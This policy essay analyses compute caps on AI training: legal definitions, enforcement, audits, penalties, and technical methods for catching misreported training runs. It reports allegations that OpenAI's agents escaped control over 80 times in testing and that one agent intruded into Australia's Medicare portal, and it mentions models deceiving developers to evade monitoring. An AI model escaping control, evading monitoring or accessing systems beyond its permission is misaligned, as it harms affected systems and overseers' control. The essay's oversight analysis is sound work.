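Inherited compute is also hard to count in practice because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. Neither Airbnb nor the attorney general could be sure whether the model exceeded the threshold.

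As a compromise, Curl proposes that California count a model's cumulative compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. Google and Microsoft would qualify, but Airbnb would not. He admits that this test has its own ambiguities. He also suggests counting a teacher model's compute towards the total for models distilled from it, which would raise the same tracing problem.

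The definition of a frontier developer, which Curl does not discuss, weakens the argument that Airbnb would qualify. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and Airbnb would have used only the compute for its own fine-tuning. A prosecutor could reply that the threshold expressly includes the original training run, no matter who did it. But the counting rule refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which most naturally means that a developer cannot split its own work into stages to stay under the threshold. The narrower reading, which would exclude Airbnb, is probably right, though a court could disagree.

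The narrower reading also has a gap, because it allows a frontier model to have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26. Neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so nobody owes any duties for the model. Affiliated companies might be able to do this deliberately, since the statute adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

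The dispute would be far more serious under the Sanders-Casar bill, which would also bar fine-tuning covered systems. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 operations, is below California's threshold but well above the bill's cap. By the architecture formula, a hospital fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or four hours on 40 H100s at 40% utilisation.

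If the compute used to train the original model counted, the hospital would be breaking the law. The cloud provider would be unlikely to notice, because the job would take about 170 H100-hours and a sensible reporting trigger is around 700,000. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove recklessness against someone who fine-tuned a Qwen model without knowing how much compute its original training run had used. The enforcer could make recklessness easier to prove by publishing a list of models that nobody may modify, but it would still be very hard to find out who was modifying them.

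If inherited compute did not count, the hospital would comply with the cap, but companies could easily exceed it in stages. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publish the weights, and two others could each add the same amount in turn. The final model would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 operations, yet each company could truthfully report staying below the limit.

Curl's middle path, which exempts companies without a substantial AI business, would not fix this. The exemption is reasonable when the duty is to publish a safety framework, because it makes little sense to require one from a holiday-rental site. Under a cap, it would encourage developers to do the last stage of training through a company that had no other AI business.

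A cap would therefore have to count inherited compute, at least when the new developer adds a substantial amount. The European Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction, generally treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That proportion is too generous for a cap, since a third of Llama's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A fixed allowance for small modifications would work better, but lawmakers would have to accept some legal fine-tuning of covered models.

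### Changing the threshold

California's Department of Technology must review the three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The statute only lets the department recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to amend the law, although Curl writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm explainer, describes the review as a response to the likelihood that more models will cross the threshold as computing improves and investment continues.

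The department has to consider federal and international thresholds, the views of interested groups, and how simple a definition is to apply. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Developers can usually predict whether they will cross a compute threshold because they plan their runs in advance, but outsiders have difficulty verifying the total as long as nobody has to report it. The department could recommend mandatory reporting to fix this without changing the threshold.

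Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required independent audits and let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's duties on cluster operators, so California has no second source of information on a developer's compute.

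A power to adjust definitions by regulation would be especially useful for a cap, because training methods can improve faster than a legislature can amend the law. But it would also let one official decide which training runs are crimes, which is a more serious power than deciding who must publish a report.

### Enforcement and proposals in 2026

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, in the state's biggest case against an AI developer so far. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate control. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The case may still involve SB 53, because the unfair competition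 law covers unlawful practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

The state is seeking penalties much lower than SB 53's maximum. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and the surrender of profits. No court has ruled on the allegations.

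The case also shows how little the state can learn from SB 53's incident reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably didn't require it to report most of these events. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the developer must report only if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model has deceived its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

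The complaint also alleges that OpenAI gave investigators an incomplete picture, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. If a company can resist questions about incidents it has already admitted to, an enforcer should expect at least as much resistance to questions about an undeclared training run.

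Newsom had already moved to change the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), his executive order of 18 September told officials to bring forward two new laws on AI auditors and to convene experts to consider adding loss-of-control events, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the definition of a critical safety incident. The experts released their recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let state officials order an emergency shutdown.

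Under one recommendation, developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, that is, to have AI systems design and build other AI systems. These would be California's first compute figures from developers, but they would not measure training compute. A company might use 10^25 operations to have AI agents write and test code, and ten times as many to train the resulting model. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations.

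Which companies SB 53 should cover was still an open question in November. Ziosi and her co-authors listed it among the design choices California faces in implementing the law.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* says the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that spend more than $100 million on compute. Invoices make spending easier to check than a count of operations, but as chips become cheaper, a developer could train ever larger models below the same spending limit. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that test with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

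New York also went further than California by requiring large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves to a new state office. The office's list will still omit any company that undercounts its operations, whether by mistake or deliberately.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general model and adds independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as laws that combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the three forbids training above a threshold.

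If states used different thresholds, a developer could count as a frontier developer in one state but not in another. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this problem will grow if more states write their own definitions, and suggests aligning these definitions with national and international standards. It cites a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

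Congress could override all these tests, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, could displace California's threshold if Congress enacted it with a clause barring states from regulating frontier developers. A narrower clause might override only state rules that conflict with federal ones, which could leave California's disclosure duties in place. Congress has been reluctant to ban state AI regulation altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill.

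Even without federal pre-emption, SB 53 lets developers comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the rule is at least as strict and the Office of Emergency Services designates it. The provision covers only incident reports, so it would not let a federal compute report replace the state's other requirements.

A federal cap at 10^25 operations could coexist with SB 53 but would leave the state law with little to regulate. California's threshold is ten times higher, so no developer could legally train a new model above it, and SB 53's duties would apply mainly to frontier models that already existed.

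## Signed statements, audits, whistleblowers and penalties

A cap would require developers to send the government the compute totals that SB 53 lets them keep to themselves. Developers would have a strong reason to understate these totals. The government can make the reports more believable by having outsiders or inspectors examine company records, punishing false reports, and paying employees who expose them.

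### Officer certification

Lying in a federal compute report would be a crime even if the cap law didn't prohibit it. Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code covers anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement doesn't have to be under oath. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism.

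Suppose a company's logs show 1.3 × 10^25 operations and a vice-president who has read them reports 9 × 10^24. Prosecutors would have a strong case, because the figure is false, it hides a breach of the cap, and the vice-president knew the truth. Other cases would be harder:

- A company that files nothing has made no statement. Courts generally treat silence as concealment only if the law required disclosure, so the cap law would have to create that duty.
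- An officer who repeats a false figure from the engineering team hasn't knowingly lied.
- A developer who chose a favourable counting rule may not have lied at all. In 2002 a federal appeals court threw out the convictions of two hospital executives over cost reports to the government, because the rules on classifying a loan's interest were unclear and the executives' reading was reasonable. Vague rules on synthetic data or abandoned runs would give developers the same defence.

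Officer certification deals with the second problem by making one senior person responsible for the figure. Congress imposed it on listed companies in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. A chief executive who willfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have applied a similar idea to AI. The June 2024 draft, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), required a yearly certification of compliance, under penalty of perjury, from the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that the amended bill imposed no new criminal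 liability. Developers would instead send "statements of compliance" to the attorney general, subject to existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies.

The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The version of *SB 1047* that the California Legislature passed set the maximum at 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that made a false statement would therefore have owed no penalty under that clause if the violation caused no harm or imminent risk, although the attorney general could still have asked a court for an order. Under a cap, the offence is the training itself, so the penalty can't depend on harm.

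The final version still required the signing officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed, the tests behind the statement, and contact details for any outsiders they had relied on. A cap should copy this requirement. An officer who signs a compute total could have to name the logs they examined, the counting method and the source of the utilisation figure. The officer would then find it harder to plead ignorance later, and investigators would know which documents to ask for.

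Even so, a signature does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, who ran the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the 2002 certification law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him.

### Outside audits

An auditor can check a company's reported figure before anyone has to prove that the company lied. Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

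The law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden writes that the auditor checks compliance with the act's obligations and the company's internal controls, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower duty to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed the bill, also has the narrower scope. It lists what the auditor's report must contain, such as material deviations from the requirements, the method of the audit and the lead auditor's signature, but the list does not include a check of training compute. As in California, a developer that undercounted its operations would escape the duty.

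The Illinois rules on independence are useful for a cap. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. However, the developer can forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, which would make it very hard to add up several months of cluster logs. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

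A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

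The regulator enforcing a cap could do the same by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second auditor can measure a factory's emissions again a month later, but once a training run has finished, the auditor would have only the records that the company had kept.

California's approach is voluntary. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. A June version of AB 1405 on CalMatters' bill tracker gave the state until 2029 to open the registry.

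*SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses an earlier version of the bill that defined two kinds of audit. One checked whether an AI system complied with state law, and the other assessed it against a more demanding safety standard. Companies would not be liable solely for missing a standard. California has no compute limit for an auditor to enforce, but an auditor could in principle check, at a developer's request, whether the developer had passed SB 53's threshold.

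The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also promises outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and they include most of the American companies that could exceed a cap many times over. But a company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty, and the audits do not appear to cover compute.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. The best guide to what such evaluators would see is a framework that Anthropic published in June, which the committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes at length. Under the framework, evaluators would get the company's unredacted risk report, its most capable models, the documents describing how it had tested them, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The framework does not list compute totals or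 cluster records.

The framework would also forbid evaluators from disclosing confidential details "such as model architecture, cost, or size". An evaluator who discovered that a run had exceeded the cap might therefore be contractually barred from reporting it. A cap law would need to override such clauses so that evaluators could report to the enforcer. It could then give embedded evaluators access to the cluster's scheduling records, which show which jobs ran on which chips and for how long.

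### Inspections

Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their fees or their access, but the Fourth Amendment prohibits them from conducting unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they picked the site under a general, neutral plan.

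The Court allows inspectors to enter businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise visits must be necessary to the scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Hotels did not qualify, even though they need licences and have long had to follow detailed rules. AI training has a much shorter history of regulation, so it probably wouldn't qualify either.

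The pending cap bill provides for complete access to companies' infrastructure, which leaves it open to this objection. The drafters could avoid the objection by having inspectors obtain a warrant for each visit and choose sites at random from the register of clusters. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit would still be a surprise. The drafters could instead make inspections a condition of a licence, as with nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every US commercial nuclear plant.

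An agency can obtain a company's documents more easily than it can enter its premises. Courts enforce a subpoena if the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. A company can't withhold its logs on the ground that they would incriminate it, although an employee can refuse to give answers that would incriminate them.

The main Senate proposal on frontier models, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. On request, a developer would have to supply the model's code, weights and training data, and detailed information about its training.

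S. 2938 grants no inspection power and does not require any officer to certify anything, but it requires the department to propose, within 360 days, ways of continuously monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the bill's latest action.

### Paying whistleblowers

Employees can tell inspectors which records to ask for. SB 53 and the Illinois act both protect safety staff who report dangers or violations, but neither law pays them for reporting. The Illinois act also lets them use a state hotline.

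Federal programmes in other fields pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was $279 million. A similar programme for car safety paid $24 million in 2021 to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was too slow to recall faulty engines.

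A whistleblower's reward depends on the size of the fine. If a developer paid $365 million for a breach, the SEC's rates of 10% to 30% would yield between $37 million and $110 million, enough to tempt most people. If the fine were $1 million, the top rate would yield $300,000, which may be less than the company shares a senior engineer would put at risk by reporting. A criminal case might end in a prison sentence and no fine. A cap law should therefore guarantee a minimum reward, perhaps $10 million, for information that leads to a conviction or stops an illegal run.

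Infrastructure staff, finance staff and billing staff at cloud providers should be eligible for rewards, but not anyone who planned the breach. Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and more than half came from two people. An enforcer with a small staff would need a quick way to reject useless reports, such as checking whether the company named has enough chips to break the cap.

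### When a breach pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating the decision to commit a crime as a calculation. A company that cares only about money will break a cap if

gain > chance of detection × penalty

A fine deters only if the chance of detection is greater than the gain divided by the fine. The gain is the extra profit from the illegal model, and the chance of detection includes the chance that the government wins the case.

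S. 2938 sets a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation. The fine applies to developers that stay out of the testing programme, withhold information or deploy a model without complying, but a cap could use the same fine for illegal training. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4. Outsiders can't know what such a model earns, so we assume that its profit equals its training cost. The table shows the chance of detection needed to deter breaches at that scale and others, if the fine runs from the start of training until the government ends the violation.

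| Gain from the breach | Violation lasts 90 days ($90 million fine) | One year ($365 million) | Three years ($1.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million (cost of renting chips for 10^25 operations) | 16% | 4% | 1.3% |
| $140 million (the same for 10^26) | Cannot deter | 38% | 13% |
| $490 million (estimated cost of Grok 4) | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 45% |
| $5 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

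"Cannot deter" means that the gain exceeds the fine, so a breach would be profitable even if the government caught every offender. The top row may overstate deterrence because it assumes that a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations earns only as much as it cost to train. If everyone else obeyed the cap, such a model could be the best on the market and earn far more. The fines shown are minimums. A court could impose more, but the bill doesn't say how it should decide.

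Other laws link the fine to the gain or to the company's size. Federal criminal law allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain, which deters a breach if the chance of detection is above 50%. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, so the $490 million breach would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above 82%. Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation would not deter a breach of this size at any detection rate.

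Taking away the model works better than raising the fine slightly. If the government also orders the company to delete the model and surrender its profits, the company keeps the gain only when it escapes detection. The breach then pays only if

(1 − chance of detection) × gain > chance of detection × penalty

If a company would gain $490 million from an illegal run, and getting caught means losing that gain and paying a $365 million fine, the chance of detection has to be above 57% to deter it. The fine alone couldn't deter the company even if detection were certain, because it is smaller than the gain. If the government catches the company before the model has earned anything, the company also loses the $490 million it spent on training, and the required chance falls to 36%. This is another reason to find illegal runs early.

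A fine also deters only a company that can pay it, and a developer could train through a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns almost nothing. SB 1047 addressed this by directing courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability.

### Prison for individuals

Prison can deter an executive when a fine would not, because a company can pay the fine, and often the executive's legal bills, but cannot serve the sentence. A chief executive might accept a 10% risk of a $365 million fine that shareholders would pay, but not a 10% risk of several years in prison. The pending cap bill's 20-year maximum is far above the five years for a false statement. The difference may matter less, though, because the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in his reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters people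 much more than the length of the sentence.

Individuals are also harder to convict than companies, because one person may have counted the compute, another planned the run and a third signed the statement, without any of them knowing the whole story. Food and drug law offers a partial solution. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation, even if he took no part in it. He was fined $250. Courts are unlikely to accept a long prison sentence on that basis, but the law setting the cap could make it a minor offence for the responsible officer to fail to prevent an illegal run, and reserve prison for those who knew or were reckless.

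### Self-certification in practice

The Volkswagen emissions case shows that a false certificate can go undetected for years. Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each year's models, and they do most of the testing themselves. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

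Road tests exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud, which regulators had not found in the paperwork. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road. They published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but the cars failed new tests by California's regulator. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA refused to certify its 2016 models.

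The threat of large penalties did not deter Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. The EPA could seek up to $37,500 for each car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in its first notice. Volkswagen later paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. The people responsible presumably thought that nobody would measure the cars' emissions on the road, which was true for about six years.

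Compute reports would be harder to check than emissions certificates. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, but an outsider can't measure a developer's cluster without the developer's cooperation or the government's help.

Companies can be slow to report incidents even when they report them honestly. In 2026, one of OpenAI's agents intruded into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company took weeks to tell the Australian government. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what had happened. But a developer that had broken a cap would have much more to lose by reporting it than OpenAI did, and the largest clusters could pass the cap long before such a slow report arrived.

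Defenders of self-reporting reply that a large training run is hard to keep secret. Engineers have to prepare the data, keep the cluster running and fix failures, and the company has to pay for chips and electricity. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists around 200 people. Any of them might talk, and the invoices would remain as evidence.

Other frauds suggest that large groups can stay quiet for years. Fifteen HealthSouth executives and managers pleaded guilty to a fraud that began in the 1990s and came to light in 2003. In 2016 the physicist David Grimes used exposed secrets, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme, to estimate that each participant has about a four-in-a-million chance of leaking per year. At that rate, if 1,000 people knew about an illegal run, the chance that one of them would expose it within three years would be just over 1%. The table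 puts the chance needed to deter a $140 million breach at 13%. Grimes meant his figure as a low estimate, and staff at AI companies are probably less discreet than intelligence officers, since they often move to rivals. Rewards for whistleblowers would raise the chance of a leak further.

Most of the 200 people would also not know they were taking part in a crime. An engineer who repairs a cluster sees jobs start and stop, but may not know the total compute, which earlier runs contributed to the model, or what the company told the government. Having many witnesses and invoices is more useful for proving a reported breach than for discovering one.

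The reply is strongest for runs like Grok 4's, which occupy most of a company's chips for months. By contrast, a three-month run of 10^25 operations would occupy only about 3% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its rental cost of $14 million is less than half a percent of the cluster's purchase price of roughly $3 billion.

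## Checking whether a declared training run is reported correctly

Suppose a developer files a signed report of a training run that took 9 × 10^24 operations, 10% below a cap of 10^25. According to the report, the model has 80 billion active weights and trained on 18.75 trillion tokens, and the run used 5,000 H100s for 52 days at 40% utilisation. In fact, the developer trained the model on about 27 trillion tokens over 75 days, which took 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

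An inspector can look for contradictions within the report, compare it with records from other companies or from the machines, or repeat parts of the training. Chips that sign records of their own activity could eventually make these checks easier, but most of the equipment for that doesn't exist yet.

### Contradictions within the report

Arithmetic is the easiest check. The architecture formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^10) × (1.875 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 operations, and the hardware formula gives the same total. The totals match because the developer chose the false token count and the false dates to make them match.

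Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. However, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the false total in the example is too low by a factor of only 1.4. Erben and colleagues consider the comparison highly feasible, since European regulators can already demand the inputs, but they concede that it would not detect fraud, because every input comes from the developer.

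An inspector who obtains the model and its training data can check some of the inputs to the compute estimate directly. A model with 80 billion weights in 16-bit format fills a file of about 160 gigabytes, so the developer can't easily misstate its size. The amount of training text is easier to misstate, because a developer can train on the same text twice without making the dataset larger.

The training logs are harder to fake. Training software normally records the time and the prediction error at each step, and regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that point. If each step handles 16 million tokens, the declared run has about 1.2 million steps, one every 3.8 seconds. To remove 23 days from the record, the developer would have to alter the step logs, the checkpoint dates, the cluster's job schedule and the engineers' messages about failures. A script could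 rewrite the logs consistently, but the messages would be harder to alter.

Erben and colleagues also suggest inferring a model's training compute from its performance on standard tests. This could flag a model that seems too good for its declared compute, but a 1.4-fold difference is too small to detect this way. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer whose methods were four months ahead of its rivals' would show the same gap.

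### Records from outside the training team

A cloud provider's invoice would quickly expose the example developer, because it would show 9 million H100-hours when the declared run needs only 6.25 million. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer such records to prove compliance. A cap law could require developers to provide them.

If a developer owns its chips, its electricity use can still be checked against the declared run. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At that rate, the declared run would have used about 8.8 gigawatt-hours and the real one about 12.6. The electricity company's meter readings would show the difference if the cluster did nothing else. If the cluster also served customers, the developer could attribute the extra electricity to them. However, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*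 (Kimpson, 2026) found that training and permitted work leave different traces in the current a chip draws.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, notes that H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power. Engineers use these counters to find faults, but the counters were not designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who could alter the readings or the software that collects them.

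Even accurate counters may not match the declared total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer that declares 10^25 operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, because the chips also repeat some calculations that the European Commission lets developers leave out of the total. An inspector who finds 4 × 10^24 undeclared operations on the example cluster can't tell from the counters whether they were this permitted repetition or hidden training.

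### Re-running parts of the run

Repeating part of the training can answer that question. Computer scientists led by Hengrui Jia proposed the method in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model, and Yonadav Shavit adapted it for regulators in 2023. It could work as follows under a cap:

1. Before training, the developer sends the regulator a hash of the training code, the data and the random seed that generates the starting weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it matches, but the hash doesn't reveal what the file contains.
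2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and sends the regulator its hash.
3. After training, the regulator picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoints, data and code for those segments, and the regulator confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The regulator starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training on machines it trusts, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

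The developer has to send the hashes before it knows which segments the regulator will choose. Otherwise it could prepare convincing records for those segments alone.

Suppose the declared run has 1,000 segments. Each took 75 minutes on 5,000 H100s, so repeating one takes 12.5 hours on 500 H100s and costs about $12,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. The developer has to store 1,000 checkpoints of about one terabyte each, which is cheap by comparison.

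If a share f of the segments is false, the chance that a randomly chosen segment is genuine is 1 − f. The chance that n random choices are all genuine is (1 − f)^n, so

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
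| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 44% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 6 |

Thirty checks would cost about $375,000, or 3% of what the declared run's compute cost. The formula assumes that the regulator might pick the same segment twice, so its chances of detecting a misreport are slightly better if it avoids repeats.

The developer can influence f by choosing which checkpoints to delete. In the example, the real run has 1,444 segments of the declared size, and the developer has to make the record look like 1,000. If it deletes 444 checkpoints spread evenly through the run, 444 of the remaining segments contain twice the training they should, and six checks will almost certainly catch one. If it deletes 444 consecutive checkpoints instead, only one segment is false, and 30 checks have a 3% chance of finding it.

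However, that single false segment would contain 445 times the declared training, so the weights would change far more in it than in its neighbours. An inspector can measure the change between consecutive checkpoints without repeating any training, and then re-run the segments with the largest changes, which Jia's group recommended checking first. The timing of the hashes would also look wrong, because the regulator would receive them every 75 minutes and then get none for 23 days. A careful developer could avoid this gap by training the whole model in secret first and then sending the hashes on a false schedule, but the jump in the weights would be harder to hide.

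Re-running an honest training run does not reproduce it exactly. Chips round their results, and thousands of chips working together may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so small differences build up. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a checking method that compares the gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) and accepts differences within a range that honest training produces. Requiring every calculation to be identical would be stricter, but it can slow training. Any tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room to construct a false record that stays within it. Ansari considers the existing protocols promising but notes that nobody has yet proved them secure.

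The regulator also needs to verify the beginning and end of the record. A developer could train a model for 4 × 10^24 operations, call the result its "random" starting weights, and then submit an accurate record of the next 9 × 10^24. The regulator can prevent this by regenerating the starting weights from the declared seed. It should also compare the last checkpoint with the model the developer actually uses, because the developer could have continued training after the record ended.

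This test would not detect a separate run that the developer left out of its logs. If a company accurately records a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and secretly trains another model with 5 × 10^25, every segment in the logs is genuine. The share f is then zero, and the regulator has no chance of detecting the second run this way, whether it checks ten segments or all 1,000.

Compute can also enter a declared run through its training data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists this as an open problem. If writing and filtering the training text with another model took 10^25 operations, a re-run would confirm that the new model was trained on that text but would not show how much compute went into producing it. Whether this matters depends on how the cap counts compute used to make synthetic data.

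### How a chip can vouch for its own work

Re-running relies on logs that the developer chose to keep, whereas hardware attestation relies on records that the chips, or devices attached to them, sign themselves. Nvidia's recent AI chips can already sign a limited report about themselves. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on running AI in protected hardware, and Ansari's survey, the process works roughly like this:

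1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It uses the measurements to derive a second key for signing reports, and signs the public half of that key with its identity key.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the owner can't answer with an old report.
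4. The chip puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs it.
5. The inspector traces the signatures back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

An attestation report from an Nvidia chip proves that the chip is genuine and is running known firmware with its security features switched on. The server's main processor can add a signed record of the software it loaded at launch. But neither includes the number of operations performed, so an inspector couldn't use them to check a declared training total.

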